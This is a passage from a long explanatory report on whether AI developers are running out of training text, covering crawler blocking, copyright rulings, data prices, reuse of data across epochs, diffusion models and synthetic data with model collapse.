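The most careful audit of these restrictions is now more than two years old. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024), from a research collective called the Data Provenance Initiative, examined 14,000 web domains behind three public training collections. Nearly 4,000 were chosen because they supplied the most text, and the other 10,000 were a random sample. The team used the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, to recover monthly copies of each site's robots.txt and terms of service from January 2016 to April 2024.

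In mid-2023, site owners had fully blocked at least one AI organisation's crawler from about 1% of the tokens in the three collections. By April 2024, the share was 5% to 7%. Among the domains that supplied the most text, the share rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33% in a year, and among the news sites in that group it reached nearly 45%. Terms of service restricted the use of 45% to 55% of all tokens.

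The robots.txt figures overstate what any one developer lost, because a site counted as restricted if it blocked even one crawler. In the largest domains in one of the collections, site owners had closed 25.9% of tokens to OpenAI, 13.3% to Anthropic and 4.1% to Meta.

Newer studies mostly count sites instead of tokens. The largest, by the web research firm Piperic, examined 71.5 million live sites and was covered in Lahore Times' *One Cloudflare Switch Hides 2.5m Websites From ChatGPT and Baidu* (2026). HasData's *The AI Crawler Block Index* (2026) comes from a company that sells scraping tools, but it has the advantage of testing the same sites twice.

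| Source | Date | Sites | Share disallowing GPTBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud and Ramaciotti | Aug–Sept 2025 | 1 million most visited | 10.6% |
| Bouchaud and Ramaciotti | Aug–Sept 2025 | 1,000 most visited | 25.2% |
| Bouchaud and Ramaciotti | Aug–Sept 2025 | 3,668 news outlets | 34.2% |
| HasData | Sept 2026 | About 10,000 most visited | 5.7% |
| HasData | Sept 2026 | 1,148 news publishers | 46.9% |
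| Piperic | Nov 2026 | 71.5 million live sites | 4.8% |

The HasData figure for popular sites may be so low partly because HasData leaves out sites that ban every bot at once. All the studies find that mainly news publishers and very large sites block crawlers. *Eight in ten of world's biggest news websites now block AI training* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that 79% of nearly 100 leading British and American news sites disallowed at least one training crawler, compared with 61 of 106 (58%) that disallowed an AI crawler two years earlier. Dow Jones, which publishes *The Wall Street Journal*, now goes further and disallows every bot that isn't on an approved list, as do about 2% of 1,000 leading English-language publishers, according to *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots* (Deck, 2026).

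Counts of robots.txt files have also become a poor guide to blocking. Between July and September 2026, HasData found that the share of news publishers disallowing GPTBot fell from 50.5% to 46.9%. But the share that served pages to requests under GPTBot's name also fell, from 54.2% to 47.2%, while 83% still served an ordinary browser. The requests didn't come from OpenAI's addresses, so sites that check addresses might treat the real GPTBot differently. Much of the drop in robots.txt bans came from Cloudflare, which had been adding a ban to some customers' files and withdrew it in September. HasData found the text gone from all 118 sites it had traced. But two months later, Piperic found that 71% of the sites disallowing GPTBot were using Cloudflare's list, and nearly all of those it rechecked still carried Cloudflare's marker. The samples differ, since HasData's sites were all popular or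 news sites, but it isn't clear that this explains the conflict.

Blocking has a limited effect on the quantity of text available for training. Demand is growing so fast that losing a third of the usable stock would make it run out less than six months sooner. Developers also still have the text they collected before sites blocked crawlers. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti sampled FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational pages from Common Crawl, and found that over 20% of the tokens gathered before 2024 came from domains that now bar CCBot from those same pages. The wider collection didn't get worse either, as the share of its text good enough for FineWeb-Edu rose from 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% afterwards.

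The loss is greater for recent, reliable news. Among outlets that a media-rating site judged highly factual, 55.4% disallow GPTBot, compared with 3.7% of those it rated low. Text from highly factual outlets fell from 0.46% of one Common Crawl collection in 2020 to 0.26% in 2025. A developer who obeys robots.txt and buys no data will still have plenty of text about current events, but less of it from reliable outlets.

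### What copyright law allows

Once a developer has copied a page, copyright law determines whether the developer may train on it. In the United States, most of the argument is about fair use, an exception that allows some copying without permission. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much the defendant took, and the effect on the market for the original. A use is more likely to be fair if it is "transformative", meaning it serves a new purpose. According to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026), no American court had settled whether AI training is fair use as of November 2026.

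In June 2025, Judge William Alsup in San Francisco ruled in a suit by authors against Anthropic that training a language model on books was fair use, as was buying and scanning printed books. He did not excuse Anthropic's downloads from pirate libraries. *The first copyright ruling on generative AI training is a win* (Lee, 2025) lists these as 196,640 books from one collection, at least five million from another and at least two million from a third. Under this ruling, a developer can train on any book it buys, but can't download books free from pirate libraries.

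Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works. The court gave final approval in July 2026. The settlement covers only conduct up to 25 August 2025, gives Anthropic no licence for future training, and doesn't cover anything its models write. It also means no appeals court will review Alsup's view of training in that case.

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria sided with Meta against thirteen authors. The decision let Meta use their books, but Chhabria said that such copying would often be illegal and that companies would generally need to pay. He was concerned that a model could flood the market with competing books. The thirteen authors had offered no meaningful evidence of this, but other authors might in later cases.

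The first federal appeals court to rule on whether AI training is fair use decided against the developer. ROSS Intelligence, a start-up, had trained a legal search tool on material built from summaries written by editors at Thomson Reuters, which had refused to sell it a licence. In September 2026 the Third Circuit held that this was not fair use. According to National Law Review's *First Federal Appellate Fair Use Ruling on AI Training*, the court reasoned that ROSS had built a direct competitor and could have used the court opinions themselves, which were free. The ruling leaves ROSS without the data, because Thomson Reuters wouldn't license it. But the tool only retrieved existing passages, and the court expressly distinguished it from AI that writes new text.

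The part of the ROSS decision most likely to affect language models is that the court counted harm to a developing market for licensing the summaries as training data. Baker Botts' *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), a law firm's analysis, points out that this is hard to reconcile with the two California rulings. Alsup held that authors have no legal right to such a market. Chhabria thought the argument circular, because a lost licence fee is a harm only if the developer needed a licence. If other courts follow the Third Circuit on this point, every deal an AI company signs with a publisher will help other publishers argue that the company should have paid them too. OpenAI's request for a New York court to declare its training fair use was still pending in November.

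European Union law has the opposite default. Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive lets anyone, including a company, copy works they can lawfully access for text and data mining, unless the owner has opted out by reserving that right. Developers then need the owner's permission. Owners have no single agreed way to opt out. *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, from the news industry standards body IPTC, refers to thirteen recommended techniques. Cloudflare's standard text had included an Article 4 reservation, so the 118 sites in HasData's study, including the Smithsonian and the investigative news site Bellingcat, lost that notice when the text disappeared.

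The EU's AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting these opt-outs and to publish summaries of their training data. An owner who learns from a summary that a developer used their site is better placed to sue or bargain, but the summaries don't by themselves remove any data or put a price on it.

### What data costs

Few prices are public. OpenAI's deal with News Corp, the parent of Dow Jones, is worth over $250 million, and three OpenAI crawlers are on *The Wall Street Journal*'s approved list. Google pays $60 million a year for Reddit's posts, according to *Stages of data gathering for AI training*, a history on a personal website.

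Books are easier to price by the token. A book of 100,000 words has about 125,000 tokens, so a trillion tokens would take eight million books. These would cost $24 billion at the settlement's $3,000 each, or $160 million if a developer could buy and scan them for $20 each, which is a guess. A trillion tokens is only about 3% of the largest disclosed training sets, so the reason to buy books is their quality.

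The biggest developers can afford these prices, but most academic groups and small companies can't. If courts decide that training requires licences, the leading developers will probably still train on much of the existing text, but fewer organisations will be able to compete with them.

### Private data

Much writing is on platforms that crawlers can't enter. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that closed content platforms such as Facebook hold about a quadrillion tokens, and messaging apps about another quadrillion. Adding both to their upper estimate for the indexed web triples it to three quadrillion. But demand would also triple in about 15 months, so the extra text delays the shortage by only about a year and a half.

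They also doubted that developers could use most of it. People didn't expect anyone to train on these messages when they wrote them, and doing so would gravely violate their privacy. Social media posts are probably worse training material than web pages. The text belongs to several competing companies, so a single training run is unlikely to include all of it.

Some people think estimates like this miss most of the world's data. IFP's *Unlocking a Million Times More Data for AI* (2025), a policy proposal, compares the 180 terabytes of text used for Meta's largest Llama 4 model with the world's estimated 180 zettabytes of digitised data, a billion times as much. OpenMined, a non-profit that builds tools for sharing private data, estimates in *No, AI hasn't run out of data* that AI has used less than 0.01% of all data.

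The figure of 180 zettabytes is misleading as a claim about text. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that people uploaded at most 500 trillion tokens of text in 2024. At 4 bytes a token, that is 2 petabytes, or about a ninety-millionth of the 180 zettabytes. Nearly all the rest must be video, machine logs, duplicate copies and the like. A language model might learn something from this data, but security footage, for example, can't replace the same amount of text from books.

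The argument is much stronger for coverage. IFP's examples include health records, financial transactions, factory sensor readings and supply-chain data. Organisations check these records because they rely on them, and the public web has little like them. A fairly small amount of this data could teach a model about work it has never seen, at least where someone recorded that work.

Owners have good reasons to withhold such records. IFP explains that a buyer of data gets a copy, which it can use to compete with the seller or pass on to others. The seller also can't foresee every use, so it can't charge for them all. A hospital also has to consider patients' privacy. Even a willing seller may have little usable data, since one patient's history may be spread across hospitals, insurers and the patient's own devices.

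IFP proposes what it calls attribution-based control. Data owners would decide which of a model's predictions their data may support, and users would decide which sources to draw on. To allow this, the system must keep each source separate. In one version, each owner trains its own part of a larger model on protected hardware, and the system combines the parts, using each only for predictions its owner has approved. In another, the records stay in the owner's database, and the model looks them up when it answers a question. Owners could then charge for each use, much as musicians earn royalties.

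The components exist, but IFP was asking the US government to fund a programme to put them together. It also claims that the extra computation needed is comparable to that of ordinary web encryption. That might be true of protected hardware, but computing directly on encrypted data is far slower. A model may also be less capable if it looks up hospital records instead of training on them. It can answer questions about the records, but it may not gain the general medical skill that training would give.

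OpenMined itself worries about AI companies getting access to private data. The companies could use it to profile and manipulate people, as social media companies have, and chatbots are more persuasive than a news feed. A few companies could also end up controlling most of the data. ChatGPT users were sending about 2.5 billion prompts a day in 2025. If the average prompt had 50 tokens (another guess), that would be about 45 trillion tokens a year, more than almost any disclosed training set. Much of it would be repetitive, and OpenAI can't train on all of it, but a new competitor would have nothing similar.

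### Scarcity by language

Access problems are worse in languages with less text on the open web. Chinese is the most striking case because so many people write it. The internet tracker W3Techs estimates that Chinese makes up 1.3% of web content, compared with nearly half for English (cited in Stan, 2026, *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips*). If that share holds across the 510 trillion tokens of the indexed web, there are under 7 trillion tokens of Chinese before filtering and perhaps 1 to 3 trillion afterwards. DeepSeek trained its latest model on 33 trillion tokens, so most of them were presumably in other languages or in code.

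The 1.3% probably understates how much online text is in Chinese, because W3Techs counts websites and much Chinese writing is on a few enormous platforms. But that extra text doesn't help most developers, because WeChat, China's main messaging app, and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, don't share their data with outside companies. Chinese publishers have also begun to ban AI training.

In June 2026 China's National Data Administration announced a plan to build validated training data sets by 2028 for manufacturing, energy, healthcare, finance, agriculture, self-driving cars and robots. The plan seems aimed more at covering these fields than at easing the shortage of Chinese prose, which is sensible if skills carry over between languages as well as GPT-2's French suggested. Chinese models can learn to reason and program largely from English text, but it can't teach them how a particular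 Chinese factory runs, and it probably won't teach them much Chinese slang or local news.

Blocking crawlers can worsen data scarcity in smaller languages. Piperic found that 17.3% of Indonesian sites disallow GPTBot, compared with 1.7% of Japanese ones, and that 95% of the Indonesian bans use Cloudflare's list. Many of the Indonesian sites' owners probably turned on a setting without thinking much about whether future models should be able to read Indonesian.

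## How far can the same data be reused?

A developer who can't collect more text can train on the same text again. Most developers of early large language models made only one pass over their data, although several passes were normal elsewhere in machine learning. The forecast that training will use up human text around 2028 already assumes that repetition multiplies the usable stock by 2 to 5. Later experiments mostly support that range. In those experiments, too much repetition made models worse, and using far more compute got more out of a small data set.

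### What a repeated token is worth

In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) trained more than 400 models, with up to 9 billion parameters, for between one and 1,500 passes over their training data. In one comparison, a model with 8.7 billion parameters that made four passes over 44 billion tokens had a loss only 0.5% higher than a model of the same size that made a single pass over 178 billion tokens.

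To describe results like this, they replaced D, the number of training tokens in the loss formula, with effective data:

D' = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and R* is a fitted constant, which came out at about 15. The formula assumes that each repeat of a token is worth slightly less than the one before, about 6% less for this value of R*. Four epochs mean three repeats, so the effective data is 1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−3/15)), or about 3.7 times the original data set. Other numbers of passes give:

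| Passes over the data | Effective data (multiples of the data set) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 3.7 |
| 8 | 6.6 |
| 16 | 10.5 |
| 40 | 14.9 |
| Unlimited | 16 |

Forty passes over the same data take 40 times as much compute as one pass, but they help only about as much as one pass over 15 times as much new data. A developer would need about six passes to reach the factor of 5 at the top of the forecast's range.

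### When repetition does harm

Under this formula, an extra pass is at worst useless. In practice, it can make the model worse by causing it to overfit. The model memorises its training examples, as AlphaGo's network for estimating the winner did, so its loss keeps falling on those examples while rising on new ones. Muennighoff and colleagues saw this in some of their runs, including models trained for 44 epochs, and acknowledged that their formula doesn't account for it.

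Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, trained models on 200 million tokens of web text. For models with 300 million parameters, more epochs lowered the loss up to a point and then raised it. Using larger models helped little. Even with the best number of epochs for each size, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, proposed a formula that allows for this harm. They trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens, for up to 16 epochs. The simplest version of their formula is:

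L = E + A/N^a + B/(U × (1 + R))^b + P × R × N/U

This formula's data term counts repeated tokens the same as new ones, but its last term adds a penalty for overfitting. P is a fitted constant. Doubling the size of the model doubles the penalty, and doubling the unique data halves it. A more complex version fits better, and in it each additional repeat does more harm than the one before.

The two formulas lead to different choices about how to use extra compute. Muennighoff and colleagues recommended increasing the number of passes over the data faster than the size of the model. Lovelace and colleagues recommend a larger model and fewer passes once the compute budget is large enough. They tested this with 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10^19 FLOP. Following the older formula, a model with 950 million parameters trained for seven passes reached a loss of 2.96. Following theirs, a model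 with 2.2 billion parameters trained for three passes reached a lower loss of 2.88.

They traced the disagreement to the 2023 team's decision to borrow its basic constants from Hoffmann and colleagues' experiments. Those constants explained only 71% of the variation in loss among the team's own single-pass runs. Refitting them raised this to 99%, and the refitted analysis matched the newer advice.

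Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, estimated the value of repeated text without relying on a fitted formula. They trained models of each size on increasing amounts of fresh text, with one pass through each amount, and used the results to find how much fresh text would have matched each run that repeated its data. A token in the second pass was worth between 87% and 102% of a fresh one. The average value of the repeated tokens fell to half that of fresh ones after four or five passes in runs that processed up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes in runs that processed 300.

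If repeated data is worth half as much as new data, training for five epochs is equivalent to having three times as much data, and training for ten is equivalent to having 5.5 times as much. Muennighoff and colleagues' formula gives 4.5 and 7.8, so it seems to overstate the value of repetition. The forecast's range of 2 to 5 still looks about right, though the top of that range is available mainly to developers who overtrain.

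Chai and Xiong also resolved a dispute over whether larger models tolerate less repetition. They found that larger models overfit sooner only when they have less unique text per parameter. With 1 billion unique tokens for every model, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 at 127 million parameters to about 4 at 2 billion. When unique data grew in proportion to model size, the best number stayed near 4 on web text, from 23 million parameters to 1.2 billion.

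The harm from repetition also depends on the kind of text. Chai and Xiong trained small models for 16 epochs on one source at a time. On books, the loss never started to rise. On code from GitHub, it ended 0.16 bits per byte above its lowest point (bits per byte is a measure of loss that doesn't depend on how a developer cuts text into tokens). Code is more predictable than prose, and repetition did more harm on the more predictable sources. Training on each chunk of text several times in a row also did far more damage than going through the whole collection several times.

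### Repeating only part of the data

Developers often repeat their best sources more than the rest, and web collections contain duplicates that filters miss. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) studied the effect of such repetition by filling 10% of each training run with repeated documents and the other 90% with fresh ones. Results were worst when a medium-sized set of documents was repeated a moderate number of times, which was between 100 and 200 for the largest model (344 million parameters).

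Repeating a tiny set thousands of times did less harm, presumably because the model could memorise it with little of its capacity. The worst choices raised the loss by only 1% to 4%. But loss falls so slowly with compute that the 344-million-parameter model did no better than a run that used two-thirds of the compute and no repeated data.

A few repeats are much safer. In one of Chai and Xiong's experiments, half of the training budget went to text that appeared twice, which raised the loss by at most 0.004 bits per byte. A developer can include an encyclopedia two or three times with little risk.

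### Getting more from a small data set

Kim and colleagues asked how good a model could get if data were fixed and compute were unlimited. Their most important change was increasing weight decay, a setting that shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step. A parameter then stays large only if the data repeatedly push it away from zero, so the model finds it harder to memorise one-off details. Developers usually set weight decay to 0.1 out of habit, but Kim and colleagues found that their largest models needed about 30 times as much.

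With that change, larger models did better again. The best single model, with 1.4 billion parameters, performed as well as the standard method would have with 2.09 times as much data. The standard method already repeated the data as often as was useful, so this gain is in addition to the gain from repetition.

Lovelace and colleagues found that raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 cut the overfitting penalty by about 70%, but it also raised the loss of models trained for only one pass over the data. The stronger setting is worth using when data are scarce and compute is plentiful. With 250 million unique tokens and 10^19 FLOP, the best run found with their formula had a loss of 3.14 with ordinary weight decay and 3.01 with the stronger setting.

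Kim and colleagues gained more by ensembling, which means training several models on the same data and averaging their predictions. The models differ only in their random starting values and the order of the data, but each seems to learn somewhat different patterns. An ensemble of five models with 1.4 billion parameters each matched the standard method given 3.75 times as much data. They also estimated a 5.17-fold gain for an infinite ensemble of infinitely large models, but that figure is less trustworthy because it relies on extrapolation.

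Running an ensemble of five models takes five times as much compute as running one, but developers can avoid most of this through distillation, which means training a student model on the output of a teacher. Kim and colleagues had an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models write text, then trained one new model of the same size on a mixture of this synthetic text and the original data. The new model kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement. Even when the teacher was a single model, the student outperformed it.

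Kim and colleagues got their most impressive result in mathematics. They further trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. An ensemble of eight such models averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, while one model trained on the full 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2%. They describe this as a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency.

That probably overstates the gain, because the model trained on 73 billion tokens used settings from an earlier project. On the 4 billion tokens, those settings gave a score of 30.6%, and processing fewer tokens per update raised it to 34.5%. A better-tuned run on the full collection might have beaten the ensemble.

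### Filling in blanks

Nearly all the models discussed so far predict text from left to right. A masked diffusion language model learns to fill in blanks instead. For each passage, the training program hides a random share of the tokens, and the model learns to restore them from the visible tokens on both sides. To write new text, the model starts with only blanks and fills them in over several rounds.

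Repeated text is more useful to a diffusion language model than to a next-token model because diffusion training hides different tokens on each pass. A next-token model is trained on the same L prediction problems every time it sees a passage of L tokens. For a diffusion model, there are 2^L ways to choose which tokens to hide, so the problems keep changing and the answers are much harder to memorise.

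Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, trained 100 diffusion models and 100 next-token models on 25 to 100 million unique tokens. They fitted the 2023 formula to both types and got an R* of about 500 for diffusion, compared with about 31 for next-token models. For diffusion, repeated text was nearly as good as fresh text for up to 100 epochs. With 100 million unique tokens, the best next-token model reached a loss of 3.71 after 50 epochs, and the best diffusion model reached 3.55 after 500.

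Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, found a similar advantage in models of up to 8 billion parameters. In one experiment, a diffusion model trained on 500 million unique tokens did about as well as a next-token model trained on 1.5 billion. They also trained two 1.7-billion-parameter models, one of each kind, on 10 billion tokens of Python code for about 150 epochs, and the diffusion model was better at programming afterward.

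*Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025), by the same team, reports that diffusion models do eventually overfit. It estimates that a model with 10 billion parameters could make about 1,100 passes over a trillion tokens before getting worse, but this is a long extrapolation.

Earlier studies cited by Prabhudesai and colleagues found that diffusion models need up to 16 times as much compute as next-token models to reach the same loss when no data is repeated. A diffusion model has to learn to predict tokens in any order, and it gets feedback only on the hidden ones. Next-token models therefore perform better until the developer has made many passes over the data. Prabhudesai and colleagues estimated that the compute at which diffusion models catch up grows with the 2.17th power of the amount of unique data, so with ten times as much text, catching up takes about 150 times as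 much compute.

### Does diffusion's advantage survive better-tuned rivals?

Both teams used the ordinary weight decay of 0.1, which Kim and colleagues had found far too weak for next-token models on repeated data. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, repeated the comparison with strong weight decay on both sides. With 257 million parameters and 100 million unique tokens, they got these losses:

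| Type of model | Ordinary weight decay | Strong weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token | 3.88 | 3.42 |
| Diffusion | 3.60 | 3.48 |

The loss reported for a diffusion model is only an upper limit on its true loss, so the final difference doesn't mean that the next-token model is better. The results were similarly close at 140 million and 664 million parameters.

Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, had already found that next-token models could outperform a diffusion model. They trained models with 600 million parameters for 120 epochs on 3 billion tokens and averaged their scores on six tests of language and common sense. The diffusion model scored 48.1% and the ordinary next-token model 46.8%. But a next-token model scored 50.0% with stronger weight decay, and 51.3% with dropout, which sets some of the network's internal values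 to zero at random during training.

There is some evidence on the other side. Prabhudesai and colleagues found that dropout didn't improve next-token models, but they applied it only to the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens. Gao and colleagues also found that dropout in those layers did little for test scores, and got their gains by applying it to the layers in between. Ni and colleagues found that dropout helped next-token models but didn't close the gap with diffusion models. However, neither team that found diffusion better had compared it with a next-token model using strong weight decay, so most of diffusion's advantage probably came from training settings.

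Hiding tokens still seems to help a little. Xu and colleagues kept the strong weight decay and trained next-token models on both the original text and a copy with random tokens hidden. The improvement was equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much unique data, but each batch had to be processed twice. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) takes the same approach. It keeps the ordinary left-to-right model and adopts only one part of diffusion training, which is showing the model many versions of each text. A developer can then reuse data more heavily without the slower learning of diffusion models.

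### What carries over to the largest models

All of these experiments are tiny by the standards of leading AI companies. Muennighoff and colleagues' largest models had 9 billion parameters, and most of the later experiments used models with fewer than 2 billion parameters and at most a few billion unique tokens. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has more than 100 times as many parameters as any model in these experiments. Lovelace and colleagues say they can't confirm that their constants hold at such sizes.

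Some of the fitted trends can't hold. Chudnovsky and colleagues found that the most damaging number of repeats falls almost in proportion as models get larger. For a model with 100 billion parameters, their equation puts that number below one, which is impossible, and they warn against reading the equation literally for very large models.

Ratios predict the harm from repeating data better than absolute sizes do. In Chai and Xiong's experiments, the harm depended on the number of repeats and the unique tokens per parameter, and model size had hardly any separate effect. A large model that makes four passes and processes 20 tokens per parameter has ratios well within the range they tested. Their equation predicts that repetition would raise its loss by about 0.01 bits per byte, which is consistent with the tiny difference that Muennighoff and colleagues measured at 8.7 billion parameters.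 Four passes will therefore probably do little harm to the largest models too.

Mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro may be an exception. Ni and colleagues trained next-token models for 96 epochs on 1 billion unique tokens. A mixture-of-experts model with 8 billion parameters, 1 billion of them active for each token, did worse than ordinary models with 1 billion or 8 billion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has about 21 tokens per parameter but nearly 700 per active parameter, so it could tolerate much more repetition if a model's tendency to overfit depends on its active parameters rather than its total.

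Reusing the whole web more heavily would take too much compute. If each of the five models in Kim and colleagues' ensemble made 16 passes, as their tuning rule suggests, the ensemble took roughly 10,000 times the compute of a compute-optimal single pass over the same text. A single pass over the web's 100 trillion distinct usable tokens would already take about 3 × 10^27 FLOP, six times the estimate for Grok 4, and nobody will use 10,000 times that much soon. Even if the 3.75-fold gain held at that scale, demand growing by a factor of 2.4 a year would use it up in about a year and a half.

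Diffusion has the same difficulty. Prabhudesai and colleagues' equation implies that a developer with Grok 4's compute should choose diffusion only if it has fewer than about 170 billion unique tokens. The equation comes from much smaller data sets, so the threshold could be far off, but leading developers have more than 100 times that much text.

These methods take little compute when the collection is small. For 1 billion tokens of specialist text, even 10,000 times the compute of an optimal single pass would be less than a hundred-thousandth of the compute used to train Grok 4. Heavy reuse is therefore most practical when a model that has already learned from the web is trained further on scarce, valuable material, such as advanced mathematics.

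### Why reuse doesn't fill gaps in coverage

Reuse can strengthen skills for which a developer has only a little data. Muennighoff and colleagues note that filtering one multilingual web collection leaves around 100 million tokens of Basque, Punjabi or Slovenian. Ni and colleagues say that a collection of robot logs or clinical records may hold only about half a billion tokens. If reuse makes such a collection worth several times its size, it could turn a poor ability into a usable one.

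However, if the collection contains no examples of a task, repeating the data won't add any. Stronger weight decay and hidden tokens help a model find general patterns in the examples it has, but they don't add new examples either.

The experiments also provide little evidence about whether reusing data widens the range of tasks a system can do. They mostly measure loss on new text similar to the training text, or scores on general tests of reading and common sense.

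Transfer from related skills can fill some gaps. Muennighoff and colleagues found that mixing Python code into English training text could help as much as doubling the number of tokens, even on tests that involved no programming. But that gain came from adding a different kind of data, which repetition cannot provide.

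## Can models write their own training data?

Repeating text can't add new examples to a collection, but a language model can write new ones. Synthetic data is training data that a model has written or transformed, and developers now produce trillions of tokens of it. A model gets its knowledge from its own training data, so its output may not teach the next model anything new. How much it can teach depends on how developers make the data.

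### Where the information comes from

In rephrasing, a developer gives a language model a web page written by people and an instruction, such as to rewrite the page as a list of questions and answers. The developer then discards obvious failures and mixes the rest with ordinary web text. The facts come from the original page, and the model mainly changes their form. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) found in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* that a rephrasing model with 1 billion parameters produced training data at least as good overall as one with 27 billion. This suggests that the rephrasing model's own knowledge doesn't matter much. Mathematics was an exception. When the models rewrote pages as worked problems, the trained model's mathematics score rose with the size of the rephrasing model, from 10.6 for the smallest to 14.3 for the largest.

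A developer can generate training text without a source document by giving a model topics or keywords and asking it to write, for example, a textbook chapter on the laws of motion. The open collection Cosmopedia has over 39 million textbooks, blog posts and stories made this way. Such text can only reorganise what the generating model learned, including its mistakes. That can still be useful, because a chapter may condense facts scattered across thousands of pages. *BeyondWeb* (2025), from DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation, compared Cosmopedia with plain summaries of web pages. Models trained partly on the summaries averaged 46.7% on 14 tests, compared with 47.1% for models trained partly on Cosmopedia and 45.5% for models trained on web text alone. Most of Cosmopedia's benefit may therefore come from condensing information.

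In distillation, the developer sends many prompts to a teacher model, usually a stronger one, and trains the student model on its answers. The student can also learn from the probabilities that the teacher assigned to every possible next token, which carry more information than the text alone. Because the student learns from what the teacher can already do, distillation helps developers catch up with the leading model or make a cheaper copy of their own best one, but it does little to improve the leading model. Generating text from prompts is also a form of distillation if the generating model is stronger than the model in training. This makes many successes with synthetic data hard to interpret, because the gains may depend on having a better model to copy.

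A developer can also have a model attempt a problem many times, then train it on only the answers that pass a check. The checker might run a program's tests, compare a final number with the known answer, or verify each step of a proof. Its results provide information the model didn't have. If one attempt in 1,000 passes, identifying it provides about 10 bits (the base-2 logarithm of 1,000). Reinforcement learning, including AlphaGo's self-play, works on a similar principle.

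Checking a model's output is the only way to teach it a skill found in neither human text nor any existing model, and this requires a reliable checker. A program can test whether code runs, but not whether an essay is insightful.

### Why models trained on their own output get worse

If developers train each new model only on unchecked text from the previous one, quality falls with each generation. Researchers call this model collapse. It happens even when the model is just a bell curve, fitted each time to samples drawn from the previous curve.

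Suppose a researcher measures the heights of 10 adults from a population with an average height of 170 cm and a variance of 100 (a standard deviation of 10 cm). The researcher fits a bell curve by calculating the mean and variance of the sample, then throws the measurements away. Next, the researcher draws 10 imaginary heights from the fitted curve, fits a new curve to those, and repeats the process. Each sample's mean lies in the middle of that sample, not at the true average, so the heights look closer together than they should. With n heights per sample, the variance shrinks on average by a factor of 1 − 1/n in each generation:

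| Generations | 10 heights per sample | 100 per sample | 1,000 per sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 99 | 99.9 |
| 10 | 35 | 90 | 99 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 61 | 95 |
| 100 | 0.003 | 37 | 90 |

With 10 heights per sample, a variance of 0.5 after 50 generations means nearly everyone is within 2 cm of the same height. That height is probably not 170 cm, because the mean also drifts.

Dividing by n − 1 instead of n corrects the average shrinkage, but the curve still collapses. Chance makes each fit slightly too wide or too narrow, and these errors compound. A 50% increase followed by a 50% decrease, for example, leaves 75% of the original variance, so the typical variance drifts towards zero.

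Words can disappear in a similar way. If a word makes up one in 1,000 tokens, there is a 37% chance that a sample of 1,000 tokens won't contain it. A model that only counted words would then give it a probability of zero, and no later generation would use it. Real language models never give a word a probability of zero, but they can make rare words and facts steadily rarer.

Larger samples greatly slow this down. In *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) worked out how fast bell curves and simple word-count models collapse, and concluded that forgetting takes a long time when each generation has many samples. Developers train on trillions of tokens, so this kind of sampling error would do little harm over a few generations.

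Language models also make errors that larger samples don't fix, because a model with a limited number of parameters can't represent human writing perfectly. *ForTIFAI* (2025) reports that a fine-tuned model with about 1 billion parameters was much more confident when predicting its own writing than unseen text. A successor trained on the model's writing would learn from text more predictable than the original data.

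The best-known account of model collapse is *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024), published in *Nature*. In the basic design of this research, each model's output replaces the data that the model learned from, so later generations never see the human originals. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) explains that the models slowly get worse and forget the "tails" of the original data, meaning its rare content, because generated text seldom includes it. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) calls the extreme case, in which a model has lost all information about the original data, "total collapse".

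### What happens when developers keep the human data

Developers normally keep their old data, so Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing data with accumulating it. They trained small language models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, on 470 million tokens of simple children's stories. Each model then wrote a new collection of the same size. In one version, the next model trained only on the new collection. In the other, it trained on the original stories plus everything the earlier models had written.

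When new data replaced old, the loss on test stories rose with each generation. By the eighth, a model with 125 million parameters was writing non-words such as "lovedk". When data accumulated, the loss stayed the same or fell. The larger size of the accumulated collection explains only part of this difference. When the team replaced the data but made each synthetic collection as large as the accumulated one, the models still got worse, though more slowly.

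They also analysed a simpler case, in which each model fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. Each new batch of synthetic data adds some error. If each batch replaces the last, the errors add up in full. If data accumulate, the newest batch is only 1/i of the data at generation i, so the error it adds shrinks as 1/i². If replacement batches grow as large as the accumulated data, the added error shrinks only as 1/i. Taking the first model's error as 1, these sums give:

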